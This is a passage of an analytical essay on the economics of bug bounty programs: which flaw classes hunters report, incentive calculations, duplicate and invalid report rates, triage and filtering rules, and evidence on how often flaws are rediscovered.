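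The pandemic surge on Bugcrowd is a better test, and the result is less favorable. The extra hunters in public programs found almost nothing new. Occasional hunters are therefore likely to add most where software is new or changes often, and where easy flaws remain. At curl, which merges more than four bug fixes a day, the 22 hunters outside the top five found 25 flaws at about $1,030 each.

A vendor that wants only the best hunters also has to identify them. It can look at their records in other programs, but success there may not carry over. The browser specialists in Hata and colleagues' data were mostly absent from the programs where the more mobile hunters did well, so a platform's leaderboard might have led a browser maker to invite the wrong people.

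## Which kinds of flaws bounties bring in

Bug bounties have a reputation for bringing in mostly shallow flaws. "Shallow" can mean that a flaw belongs to a common class, that it does little harm, that a scanner could find it, or that a person could find it quickly. Whether bounties deserve the reputation depends on which meaning is used, because a flaw that is shallow in one sense is often not shallow in another.

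### Common, minor, easy or quick

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the standard example of a shallow flaw. A vulnerable website displays text that a visitor has typed, perhaps in a search box, without checking whether it contains code. An attacker could use this flaw to run code in other people's browsers and take over their accounts. A hunter can test for it by entering a harmless line of code and seeing whether a message pops up. The test takes about a minute, works on almost any website and is easy to automate.

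XSS can be serious, though. If the site stores the attacker's code, for example in a comment, it runs for everyone who opens the page. Bugcrowd's *The State of Bug Bounty* (2015) rates such flaws as high priority. The second most common class in that report was cross-site request forgery (CSRF), where a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send an unwanted request to another site where the visitor is logged in. A CSRF flaw earned Bugcrowd's largest reward up to then, $10,000, because it let a user reset an administrator's password on a well-known e-commerce platform.

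Some flaws are also quick for a person to find but hard for a scanner to detect. With an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), for example, a customer can change the invoice number in a web address and see someone else's invoice. Trying this takes seconds, but a scanner needs data on which customer each invoice belongs to. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) reports that 40% to 70% of IDOR flaws at financial companies led to a full account takeover.

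Flaws found by automated tools are no longer necessarily minor. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine (remote code execution). That figure isn't specific to bounty programs.

### What hunters report

From July 2024 to June 2025, hunters sent HackerOne's programs about 84,900 valid reports. The last column divides total rewards by valid reports, including any that earned nothing:

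| Class | Share of valid reports | Change in a year | Reward per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | 15.5% | −14% | $635 |
| Improper access control | 10.3% | +18% | $1,001 |
| Information disclosure | 9.4% | −2% | $584 |
| Misconfiguration | 7.2% | +29% | $445 |
| IDOR | 7.1% | +29% | $1,265 |
| Business logic errors | 2.4% | +19% | $1,131 |
| SQL injection | 1.4% | −23% | $1,074 |

A business logic error is a gap in a company's own procedures, such as a refund that a customer can claim twice. SQL injection lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary text field.

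XSS ranks first partly because of how HackerOne draws its categories. HackerOne lists IDOR separately from improper access control, although IDOR is a kind of access-control failure, and the two together made up 17% of reports. In an earlier ranking, HackerOne split XSS into subtypes, which put improper access control first with 13%.

The share of XSS has varied. It was 17.9% at Bugcrowd between January 2013 and June 2015, which SecurityWeek's *Invitation-Only Bug Bounty Programs Becoming More Popular* rounded up to 20%. At HackerOne it was 26% in 2017, according to HTML Goodies' *HackerOne*. The 2025 figures imply a fall from about 19% to 15.5% in one year. HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* describes this as the first decline in XSS reports, but the company's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024) had already recorded a 10% drop the year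 before.

Bug bounty programs are receiving more reports of access-control flaws. Over five years, HackerOne's reports of insecure direct object references (IDOR) grew by 116% and of improper access control by 66%, compared with 10% for cross-site scripting (XSS). HackerOne attributes part of the latest rise to relabeling, because hunters and triage staff now use the "improper authorization" label less. But relabeling explains very little of the rise, since that category lost only about 115 reports in a year while the other two gained about 2,700. In 2025, Bugcrowd also reported that critical access-control flaws had risen by 36% and become its largest critical category.

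HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports on its platform in the year to June 2026, and reports about source code tripled. Reports of AI flaws rose 222% over two years. They rose 210% in the first year, so they grew only about 4% in the second if HackerOne counted them the same way.

Most valid reports describe flaws of modest severity. About 28% of HackerOne's valid reports in 2024–25 were rated high or critical, compared with 9% of Bugcrowd's in 2013–15 (729 of 7,958 distinct valid reports). The platforms rate severity differently, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that hunters have become three times better at finding serious flaws. Bugcrowd's *Priority One Report* records a small shift toward serious flaws, with the most critical submissions up 65% while all submissions rose 50%.

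### Why quick checks pay

A program that pays only for the first report of a flaw favors checks that are quick and work on many targets. Suppose a hunter has 100 hours. A check for cross-site scripting (XSS) takes ten minutes per website and has a 2% chance of finding a new flaw worth $500, so it earns an average of $60 an hour. The hunter could instead spend all 100 hours on one product, with a 25% chance of finding a flaw worth $10,000 and a 30% risk that someone else reports it first. That search earns an average of $17.50 an hour. The vendor would have to offer about $34,000 for the flaw to match the hourly earnings from the quick checks.

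The quick checks are also much less risky. In 100 hours the hunter can test 600 websites and expect about 12 rewards, whereas the long search ends with nothing 82.5% of the time. The hunter can also reuse a quick check on the next program that opens, while the knowledge of one product gained in a long search is often useless elsewhere.

This advantage shrinks as more people run the same check. If the chance of finding a new XSS flaw falls from 2% to 0.5%, the check earns $15 an hour and the long search becomes the better choice. Automation may be lowering that chance. Williams reports in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that automated hunters sent HackerOne more than 1,100 reports. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of those were XSS. That is only about 420 XSS flaws, but human hunters also use automated tools.

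In HackerOne's 2026 survey of 408 active hunters, 68% said AI had led them to look for more complex flaws with higher rewards, and 72% named business logic errors as their fastest-growing category. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said it will become harder to earn money from routine findings (Zorz 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). The survey figures are self-reported, but they are consistent with the fall in XSS reports.

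Hunters also favor breadth when they aren't paid. In *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen and Allodi examined 158,794 flaws that 703 hunters had reported by October 2017 on Open Bug Bounty, which did not pay them. One hunter reported more than 23,000 flaws. Only 26% of the affected websites had more than one reported flaw, although a site with one XSS flaw seems likely to have others. The platform accepted only XSS and CSRF flaws, so the data can't show which classes of flaw hunters prefer.

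Ruohonen and Allodi infer that hunters were running scanners across the web. The most productive hunters reported nearly all the flaws on obscure websites, which is the pattern expected from a scanner following links rather than a person picking famous targets. Hunters on the platform competed for recognition, so any reward that grows with the number of findings may encourage this kind of search.

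Searching widely but carelessly earns little, however. Bugcrowd's most prolific hunter in 2015 had sent 1,094 reports, had 4% of them accepted, and earned about $20 per valid report. The best-paid hunter had sent 292 and averaged $306 per report.

### What bounties leave for attackers

If hunters and attackers look for different flaws, a vendor can fix hundreds of bugs without removing many of the ones attackers know about. In 2015 Katie Moussouris of HackerOne, Michael Siegel and James Houghton of MIT, and Ryan Ellis of Harvard built a model of this problem with funding from Facebook. They used system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities grow and shrink over time, to track the attackers' stock of secret flaws. That stock shrinks when defenders find and fix the same flaws.

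Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* explains that defenders gain most from finding the flaws that attackers already have. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws that its vendor doesn't know about, and attackers know 20 of them. If bounty hunters report 100 flaws at random, they remove about two of the attackers' 20. They remove fewer if they mostly find easy flaws while attackers hold hard ones.

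In the model, bounties work best for young software that few outsiders have examined. *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* (Lemos, 2015) reports that bounties mainly remove easy flaws. For mature software, paying people to build better discovery tools reduces attackers' stock of flaws more efficiently than paying for individual flaws. HackerOne then announced that the Internet Bug Bounty, a program for widely used internet software, would also reward such tools.

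This result depends on tools helping defenders more than attackers. Moussouris told Lemos that most people who find flaws for attackers use few tools and rely on a knack for the work. But if attackers find flaws through insight that no tool can copy, a defender's tool is unlikely to find the same ones. Moussouris accepted that well-funded attackers such as intelligence agencies would be largely unaffected, so defenders would mostly be protected against ordinary criminals. The assumption is also less plausible now because, according to Williams, state-sponsored attackers use AI to automate their operations.

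Moussouris also argued that defenders can't simply outbid attackers, because if ordinary flaws earned six-figure rewards, developers would quit their jobs to hunt for them and nobody would be left to fix them. This is a reasoned guess rather than an estimate. Apple's and Google's million-dollar rewards don't test it, because few developers could carry out the attacks that earn them.

Siegel said the team drew on existing research, interviews with experts and data. In her account, Moussouris names no dataset to which the team fitted the model, and the team planned to add organizations' data on their programs' results later. The advantage of tools therefore follows from the model's assumptions, and the team did not measure it.

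### Paying for harder work

Vendors can change the incentives by offering rewards for full exploit chains, which pay researchers directly for deeper work. After Google raised its rewards in 2024, it received more reports of flaws in its most sensitive systems, though reports of severe flaws increased much less.

For live hacking events, HackerOne invites nearly 100 leading hunters to work on one vendor's systems for about three weeks, with new targets, higher rewards and direct access to the vendor's staff. At these events, 34% of reports are high or critical severity, compared with 27% across the platform. Hunters also work together, and in 2023 joint efforts produced 48% of valid reports and earned 69% of the reward money. In a Bugcrowd survey described in Digital IT News' *Inside the Mind of a Hacker*, 61% of hunters said they find more critical flaws in teams. The best hunters working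 on fresh targets would probably do well under any rules, so the seven-point difference probably overstates what the format itself adds.

A research grant pays a hunter to search whether or not the search succeeds. In the example above, a grant of $4,250 would make the 100-hour search as attractive as the quick checks while leaving the reward at $10,000. The vendor would spend about $34,000 per new flaw on average, the same as if it had raised the reward to $34,000 instead. The grant moves the risk of failure from the hunter to the vendor, which helps if hunters can't afford months without income. But it also lets a hunter take the money and do little work, so grants suit people with a strong record. The Google study left out grant-funded findings, so it can't show whether grants bring in deeper flaws.

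Ordinary bounties can also find flaws that earlier testing missed. Instructure, which makes software for schools and universities, has published its security assessments since 2011. In 2014 it used Bugcrowd on the same annual budget and, according to Bugcrowd, got more than three times as many valid findings as in the previous three years combined. The comparison doesn't account for how severe the flaws were, and Bugcrowd had a commercial interest in publishing it.

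### Where the skew comes from

The kinds of flaws reported to bounty programs probably depend mostly on the kinds present in web software. On HackerOne, blockchain companies receive 65% fewer XSS reports than average and more reports of business logic errors, while government agencies, which have many old websites, receive more XSS reports. Both groups use the same platform and generally pay only for the first report of a flaw, so that rule can't explain the difference. Rewards might explain some of it, because the median payment for a critical flaw is $60,000 at crypto companies and $6,500 in government.

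Paying for results doesn't seem to be why many bounty findings are minor. In HackerOne's penetration tests, where a vendor hires testers for a set engagement, 16% of findings are high or critical severity, compared with 25% in its bounty programs. Testers may report small problems that bounty hunters would skip, which would lower their percentage. Penetration tests find more weak cryptography and design problems, while bounty programs find more flaws that let users exceed their permissions.

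The evidence is mixed on whether reward tables influence which flaws hunters report. Reports of business logic errors rose by 19% in 2024–25 even though the average payment for one fell by about 20%, so hunters don't closely follow the payment for each type of flaw. HackerOne also found that programs with a high share of serious findings pay $3,300 at the 95th percentile, compared with $2,000 at other programs. But a program whose software has worse flaws will pay larger rewards under any table.

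HackerOne also examined 68 cases in which a program cut rewards by at least 20%, and found that valid reports fell by an average of 22% over the next 12 weeks. It writes that critical reports dropped by half, but according to the accompanying graphic, they dropped in half of the programs. If the graphic is right, a program was as likely to see no drop in critical reports as a drop. The analysis also has no comparison group, so some of the overall fall could be the usual decline as programs age.

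Bounties probably have their largest effect on flaws that take weeks of unpaid work on a single product to find. Platform statistics can't measure that effect because they include only the flaws that someone looked for and reported.

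## Duplicate and invalid reports, and rules for reducing them

In most of the available figures, at least three-quarters of the reports hunters sent were either duplicates or invalid. Duplicates mainly hurt hunters, who usually earn nothing for them, while invalid reports take up the time of the vendor's staff, who have to work out that nothing is wrong. In *Devising Effective Policies for Bug-Bounty Platforms and Security Vulnerability Discovery*, Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags (2017) attribute the difficulty of running bounties at scale to misaligned incentives and misallocated effort. Misaligned incentives lead to invalid reports because hunters gain little by checking their findings, and misallocated effort leads to duplicates because many hunters search the same places.

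### Measured rates

Bugcrowd's early figures cover 37,000 reports to 166 programs from January 2013 to June 2015. Of these, 7,958 (21.5%) described distinct valid flaws. SecurityWeek reported that hunters got paid for about one report in five, but it was probably referring to these valid flaws. The share that earned money was probably lower, because some Bugcrowd programs pay only in reputation points.

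Two of the newest figures come from people in the industry. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, by HackerOne's co-founder, Rice (2026), gives figures for that platform in March 2026. *Needle problem?*, by Casey Ellis (2026), Bugcrowd's chief executive in 2015, repeats numbers from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. For 2018, Laszka provides a research summary, *Towards Efficient and Scalable Crowdsourced Vulnerability Discovery using Bug Bounty Programs*.

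| Reports covered | Distinct valid | Duplicate | Invalid | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd, public programs, 2013–15 (part of the 37,000) | 18% | 40% | 35% | SecurityWeek |
| Bugcrowd, private programs, 2013–15 (part of the 37,000) | 36% | — | 26% | SecurityWeek |
| HackerOne, all reports before it tightened its rules in 2015 | — | — | 54% | Laszka and colleagues |
| HackerOne, all reports after the new rules | — | — | about 25% | Laszka and colleagues |
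| A leading platform, public programs, 2018 | 23% | 51%, including "informative" | 26% | Laszka |
| Bugcrowd, March–May 2019 (21,157 reports) | 16% | 29% | 55% | Zrahia and colleagues |
| Bugcrowd, March–May 2020 (53,098 reports) | 8% | 41% | 51% | Zrahia and colleagues |
| HackerOne, March 2026 (46,947 reports) | about 25% | — | — | Rice |
| Microsoft, 2026 (about 10,000 reports a month) | — | — | 24% | Ellis |

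The rows aren't strictly comparable. Some counts treat "informative" reports, which may be accurate but need no action, as invalid, while others don't. Microsoft's 24% is the share of reports with "nothing to fix". Rice doesn't explain how duplicates affect the 25%, which HackerOne (2026) describes elsewhere as findings "confirmed exploitable".

Comparisons within one source are safer. Bugcrowd's public programs received 1.9 invalid reports for every distinct valid one, while its private programs received 0.7. Bugcrowd's valid rate fell during the pandemic because of duplicates, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that hunters are careless.

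HackerOne's reports rose by 76% in the year to March 2026, while the valid share held at about 25%. With that share, valid reports rose from about 6,700 a month to 11,700, and other reports rose from 20,000 to 35,200. These figures are hard to reconcile with HackerOne's annual totals, in which valid reports grew by only 9% between the year to June 2025 and the year to June 2026. If valid reports had matched the previous year's level through January and run 76% above it from February to June, the annual total would have grown by about 32%. The valid share may have slipped during the spring, or many reports may still have been waiting for a verdict when HackerOne counted. Writing for HackerOne in *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026) reports that volume between July and September was 130% higher than a year earlier and that the balance of good to bad reports is improving, which suggests that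 it had been worse.

### What screening costs

Suppose a vendor receives N reports and spends c on triage for each, and a share v of them are valid and new. It spends cN and gets vN flaws, so

screening cost per valid finding = cN ÷ vN = c ÷ v

If triaging a report takes about two hours of an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, it costs about $150. Screening then costs $1,000 per valid finding when 15% of reports are valid and $3,000 when 5% are, not including the reward. The cost rises faster as the valid share gets lower. A drop from 25% to 20% adds $150 per valid finding, while a drop from 10% to 5% adds $1,500.

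The formula assumes that every report takes the same effort to check, but Ellis points out that obvious junk is cheap to close. The expensive reports look real and take a skilled person an hour to rule out. Suppose that, of 100 reports, 15 are valid, 35 are plausible but wrong, and 50 are junk. If each valid or plausible report costs $150 to check and each piece of junk costs $5, screening costs $517 per valid report. Blocking all the junk would double the share of valid reports to 30% but cut the cost only to $500.

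The workload from empty reports can also grow while their share of all reports falls. Microsoft's "nothing to fix" rate peaked at 42% before falling to 24%, but the number of reports grew tenfold. At 1,000 reports a month, a 42% rate would have meant 420 empty reports. At 10,000 a month, a 24% rate means 2,400. Each takes an engineer at least an hour, so 2,400 of them occupy about 15 people full time.

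Filters block some real flaws, so screening cost alone is not enough to judge them by. If a program receives 1,000 reports, 15% of them valid, and spends $150 screening each one, a filter that stops 60% of the bad reports and 10% of the good ones cuts the cost per valid finding from $1,000 to $528. The filter saves $78,750 but loses 15 flaws, which is $5,250 saved per flaw lost. The vendor benefits only if the lost flaws would have done less than $5,250 of damage each, on average. Bugcrowd built its queues on the principle that triage should never dismiss a real flaw. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but says it fails when AI can produce plausible reports in huge numbers.

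### Duplicates, slow fixes and partial payment

Other hunters can keep finding a flaw until the vendor fixes it. If they find it r times a month on average and the fix takes T months, the vendor should expect r × T duplicates. With one rediscovery every two months, the vendor should expect about 0.25 duplicates if the fix takes two weeks and three if it takes six months. Doubling the number of hunters roughly doubles r if the newcomers search the same way as the existing hunters.

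Vendors on HackerOne are fixing critical flaws faster, in a median of under 15 days, but total fixes rose by only 19% in the year that reports rose by 76%. Rice says the backlog is at a record high. Another hunter can spend a week, unpaid, finding a flaw that is already in it. Lee reports especially high duplication in programs that cover open-source code, because several hunters run AI scanners on the same files.

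Hunters also compete with the vendor's own tools. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, reports in *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) that duplicates have risen and that hunters had been able to race some of its internal tools. It now reserves seven days for those tools to find a flaw, longer than before. Mozilla hopes this will push hunters toward original work, but it also means that a hunter can be the first person to report a flaw and still not get paid.

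Partial payment for duplicates would spread the risk among hunters, but it can be expensive. Bugcrowd's public programs received 2.2 duplicates per distinct flaw in 2013–15, so paying 10% of the normal reward for each one would have added 22% to reward spending. At the 2020 rate of 5.1 duplicates per distinct flaw, it would have added 51%. A vendor could instead divide one fixed reward among everyone who reports the flaw, but that encourages cheating. If two hunters find the same flaw, each should get half, but one who files again from a second account gets two-thirds. Partial payment also doesn't reduce duplicates, and it could increase them by making crowded targets more attractive. Faster fixes are the better remedy because they help both hunters and users.

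### Rules that limit who can report, and how often

A reputation score lets a vendor refuse reports from people who are often wrong. HackerOne's score, Signal, reflects the quality of a hunter's past reports. HackerOne says its Signal requirement and its limits on how often hunters can report cut the share of invalid reports from 54% to about 25%. This is the clearest before-and-after figure for any filter, but the company introduced both tools together, and nobody counted the valid reports the tools kept out.

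Newcomers have no score, so HackerOne allows them a limited number of trial reports. Node.js, a project that lets JavaScript run outside a browser, received over 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than its team could handle, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). It then required a Signal of 1.0 but still accepted trial reports from newcomers. By February 19 it had stopped accepting those too, and newcomers now have to contact the security team on Slack. If every program did this, nobody could earn a first score. Productive newcomers contributed to Google's gains after its 2024 reward increase, so shutting newcomers out risks losing useful reports.

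Trial reports are also easy to abuse if a banned hunter can open another account. HackerOne tried to prevent this in the third quarter of 2026 by checking the identity of everyone who submits to a bounty program. The check should make bans and low scores harder to escape, though it will also deter hunters who want to stay anonymous.

A rate limit makes hunters choose which findings to send. It is simple to run because it needs no judgment about quality, but it restricts an accurate hunter with 20 real flaws as much as a careless one with 20 false alarms. Apple adopted a related rule in 2026, a cap on the number of open reports, which raised concerns about delays to credible ones (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). Under this kind of cap, hunters can file fewer reports if the vendor is slow to resolve them. For example, with a limit of five open reports, a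 hunter can file 130 a year if each takes two weeks to resolve, but only 30 if each takes two months.

Vendors can go further and invite only hunters they trust, as GitHub did for part of its program in 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In Bugcrowd's early data, the share of valid reports was twice as high in private programs as in public ones. Part of that advantage exists because private programs get first pick of the best hunters, so it would shrink if every program went private. Invitations are also a weak remedy for duplicates. Up to 38% of reports to those private programs were not invalid but did not count as new valid reports either, and most of these were presumably duplicates.

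Ellis calls such restrictions a "Band-Aid". A vendor needs to know about a real flaw whatever the record of the person who found it, and Ellis would rather improve hunters' tools and training. This is a fair objection to permanently banning newcomers, but a weaker one when a small project's volunteers can't read all the reports they already have.

### Rules that make a bad report harder or costlier to send

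A vendor that requires proof can judge the report itself rather than the person who sent it. Mozilla now pays only for reports with a simple test case that its staff can reproduce, for example by running a version of Firefox that detects memory errors. GitHub, in *Raising the bar*, asks newcomers to prepare a working demonstration before they submit. Hunters can usually produce one if the flaw is real, and if it isn't, they will often discover the mistake by trying. The vendor also saves time, because running a test is quicker than reasoning through a page of plausible text.

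Requiring proof works best for flaws that cause a visible failure, such as a crash. Proof is harder to provide for a design weakness, or for a flaw that a hunter could demonstrate only by reading other customers' data. Some hunters will also drop real findings because demonstrating them would take days. Mozilla reduces this problem by still accepting reports without proof, at a lower priority and with no reward.

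Deposits make hunters pay for bad reports. When Laszka and colleagues wrote in 2016, no program had adopted Schechter's submission fee, because it would have kept many hunters away. Some platforms for blockchain software now take refundable deposits. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets the deposit at 25 USDC (about $25), which the hunter loses if the report is invalid, even through an honest mistake. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives $100 as an example deposit. Cantina refunds the deposit for honest mistakes, but not for AI-generated reports or deliberate exaggeration of a flaw's severity.

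A small deposit does little to deter weak reports when rewards are large. The submission threshold derived earlier implies that a hunter who can write a report for $0.50 and risks a $25 deposit for a $1,000 reward should submit anything with at least a 2.5% chance of success. The threshold falls to 0.04%, or about one in 2,350, for a reward of $60,000, the median payment for a critical flaw at crypto companies on HackerOne. Raising the threshold to 5% would take a deposit of nearly $3,200, which many good hunters couldn't afford. Cantina's approach is easier on honest hunters, but it gives them less reason to check their work, and someone has to judge which reports look machine-made.

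### Letting the platform read the reports

Platform triage reduces the vendor's work without turning any hunter away. On HackerOne, software agents now process close to half of all reports, closing clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action. In October 2026, the platform validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours and triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier. In the previous quarter, report volume had reached roughly 2.3 times its earlier level, so triage was only just outpacing it.

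Lee says the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts but gives no error rate. At March's volume, half of all reports is about 23,500 a month, so wrongly closing 1% of them would mean 235 mistakes a month. If a hunter comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it. That should catch some mistakes, but not those where the hunter assumes the software was right or has stopped bothering to argue.

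### Written rules

Some hunters submit invalid reports because they misunderstand what the vendor wants. Laszka, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied the written rules of 111 public programs on HackerOne as they stood in January 2016. Among the 77 programs with a detailed history, the rules averaged 481 words and ranged from 72 to 1,744. Many programs banned or limited automated scanning because it produces false alarms. Only ten of the 111 had statements on all three of duplicates, legal action and public disclosure. Sixty had none, so their hunters couldn't tell from the rules whether they would be paid for a duplicate.

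The study used a regression on 58 programs to relate these features to the number of flaws fixed, controlling for average reward, the program's age and the website's popularity. Longer rules were associated with more fixed flaws in three of the four versions of the model, as were explicit statements on duplicates and disclosure. Readability made no clear difference. The link with longer rules may be because companies with more products need longer rules and have more flaws to find. The study also didn't measure invalid reports, so it can't show that clearer rules reduce them. Clearer rules take little effort to write, though, so they are still worth trying.

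### Disputes over verdicts

The vendor usually judges flaws in its own product and decides what they are worth. Ozment's worry about false duplicates still applies, because the hunter normally can't see the report that supposedly came first. A vendor can also avoid paying a reward by calling a report merely informative. Hunters therefore have reason to suspect even an honest vendor. Ellis describes many hunters "ranting at triagers" in 2026 and considers some of the frustration justified.

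Many disputes arise without bad faith. Sherlock's *Criteria for Bug Bounty reports validity*, from another blockchain platform, treats reports with the same root cause as duplicates, as Google does, even when the problem appears in different programs. A hunter who has spent days on the second program may think the flaw is separate, while the vendor sees one mistake to correct. Sherlock also refuses to pay for the later report if the vendor hasn't fixed the problem described in the first, so the hunter loses the payment because the vendor was slow.

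Some platforms require the vendor to prove that a report is a duplicate. Sherlock's rules forbid a vendor from calling a report known or a duplicate without clear evidence, and bind both sides to its dispute process. The rules for Firedancer, a blockchain program on Immunefi, go further by treating a report as valid and eligible for a reward if the vendor can't prove that someone had already reported the issue. These rules protect hunters from false claims that a report is a duplicate, but not from disputes over severity, which can change a reward just as much.

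Hunters can take a dispute to HackerOne's mediation team or, on Code4rena, appeal to judges chosen by its staff, whose decision on validity, severity and payment is final. But Code4rena's rules require the vendor's permission to appoint the judges, and a report that gets no reply within 14 days is closed by default, so a vendor can reject a report by ignoring it. Platforms also depend on vendors for their income, which gives hunters a reason to doubt that the mediators are impartial. Publishing how often appeals succeed would help hunters judge whether an appeal is worth the effort, and would give vendors an error rate to weigh against the money their filters save.

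## Discovery over a program's life, and comparison with other ways of finding flaws

Vendors pay for reports of flaws so that attackers will have fewer flaws to use, but the number of reports doesn't show whether attackers do have fewer. Fixing 100 flaws does little good if attackers would never have found them, or if the vendor's own staff would have found them a week later. Better evidence comes from how findings change as a program ages, how often two people find the same flaw, and which flaws attackers have used.

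### Why hunters move on

Maillart and colleagues followed 35 public HackerOne programs up to February 2016. Most programs received a burst of findings within weeks of launch. After that, the weekly number fell roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. A program with 20 findings in its first week would have about eight in its tenth week and four a year after launch. Exceptions included Twitter, whose findings stayed almost constant, and the social network VKontakte, whose findings peaked months after launch.

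The explanation that Maillart and colleagues offer is what a hunter can expect to earn. They number each hunter's findings in a program 1, 2, 3 and so on, and call this number k. The frequency of k-th findings falls as k^−1.85, so for every 100 hunters with a first finding, about 28 have a second and one or two have a tenth. A hunter's total earnings grow as k^1.40, which is faster than in proportion because later findings pay more. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45. The dollar amounts below assume that the first finding pays $500:

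| Finding number (k) | Hunters who reach it, per 100 with one finding | Total earned by then | Expected payoff relative to k = 1, one program | Expected payoff relative to k = 1, all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $500 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 28 | $1,320 | 0.73 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 5 | $4,760 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.4 | $12,560 | 0.35 | 1.55 |

The last column counts a hunter's findings across all programs. Here the frequency falls only as k^−1.05 while earnings grow as k^1.24, so the expected payoff rises slowly with k. Maillart and colleagues conclude that hunters do better by spreading their work across programs than by searching one program more deeply. In their simplest regression, each additional program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing program. Sridhar and Ng, who also had data on private programs, found no clear effect of new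 programs on reports to existing ones.

However, the exponent of −1.85 describes hunters as a group, not any one hunter's odds. By the same formula, only 28% of hunters with one finding go on to a second, but 82% of those with nine go on to a tenth. A hunter who has already done well in a program may therefore have good reason to stay, and the falling payoff is closer to what a newcomer should expect. The calculation also omits time spent searching, which Maillart and colleagues couldn't observe. If a tenth finding takes five times as long as the first, even a successful hunter might earn more elsewhere.

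### Fewer flaws or less searching

Reports also decline with age in the HackerOne records that Sridhar and Ng used. Following the same programs over time, they estimated that a program received 0.128 fewer valid reports a month for each month it aged. Programs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of age are 20 months apart, which implies 2.56 fewer reports a month for the older program, a large drop when the median program receives four. The effect was only a sixth as large, and could have been due to chance, when they compared different programs without allowing for lasting differences between them. They also had no data on scope. Vendors that add systems to a program give hunters new flaws to find, so the decline for an unchanged set of systems may be steeper.

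Such a decline can mean safer software or less searching. Suppose a program receives reports of ten new flaws a month in its first year and five a month in its second. If hunters searched 1,000 hours a month in both years, each flaw took twice as long to find in the second year. If they searched only 500 hours a month in the second year, the remaining flaws were as easy to find as before.

The most direct way to tell these apart is to measure how much hunters search, for example by giving them test accounts and logging their activity. A vendor could also hire a team for the same number of days each year and see whether it finds less. A third method is to plant harmless flaws. If hunters report 10 of 20 planted flaws in the first year and 5 of 20 similar ones in the second, they are probably searching less, and a fall in real findings is weak evidence that security has improved.

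Before most bounty programs existed, researchers argued about whether the discovery of flaws slows over time. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, examined 1,391 flaws from a public database and grouped them by the year a vendor introduced them. Discoveries clearly declined over time only for the flaws introduced in 1999. Even an analysis that exaggerated the decline gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, the time people would take to find half of the flaws. Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, in which case finding and fixing flaws had not measurably improved the software.

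Ozment replied in 2005 with *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, which used more careful data on one version of OpenBSD, an operating system. Two statistical models fitted the data, and both implied that there were fewer flaws left to find. A later analysis by Ozment and Schechter found a later and slower decline, but confirmed that people were reporting fewer flaws in the old code. Neither side had solved the problem of accounting for search effort. The models need time to be adjusted for the number of people searching, but Rescorla's only measure of effort was the number of flaws found, which is what the models were meant to explain.

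### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can't watch attackers search, so they mostly measure rediscovery among people who report flaws. In a June 2004 mailing-list exchange, Rescorla called the extent of rediscovery an open question that had not received enough study.

Ozment made an early estimate by counting the flaws that Microsoft security bulletins credited to more than one finder. There were 14, just under 8% of the total. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked for duplicates among 2,679 flaws in four products, nearly all of high or critical severity. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, used a larger set of reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They separated the stable releases that the public uses from development releases, which mostly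 testers use.

Herr and colleagues describe a different approach by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained a private collection of 207 flaws that attackers could use without the vendor's knowledge, and checked how many of them other people later found and made public.

| Study | Flaws covered | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft, 2002–04 | 7.7% |
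| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–17 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox, 2012–16 | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2015–16 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, 2014–16 | 3.5% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, development releases | 4.3% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | 9.3% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, development releases | 12.4% |
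| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, 14 years | 5.8% within a year |

The first version of *Taking Stock* gave higher rates, which CyberScoop reported as 15% to 20% a year. Herr and colleagues had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chromium's records, but many of these marked flaws that Google's own testing system, or one person, had reported twice. After the correction, the rate for all four products together was 12.7%.

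The remaining gap between this and RAND's figure is widest in the short run. Within 90 days, fewer than 1% of RAND's flaws had become public, whereas hunters or staff had rediscovered 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws after three months. But Herr and colleagues counted cases where any two parties told the vendor about the same flaw, while RAND counted public discoveries of flaws that someone was keeping secret. According to Flashpoint, a security company, RAND suggested that people who collect flaws for attacks may look for different flaws than people who report them.

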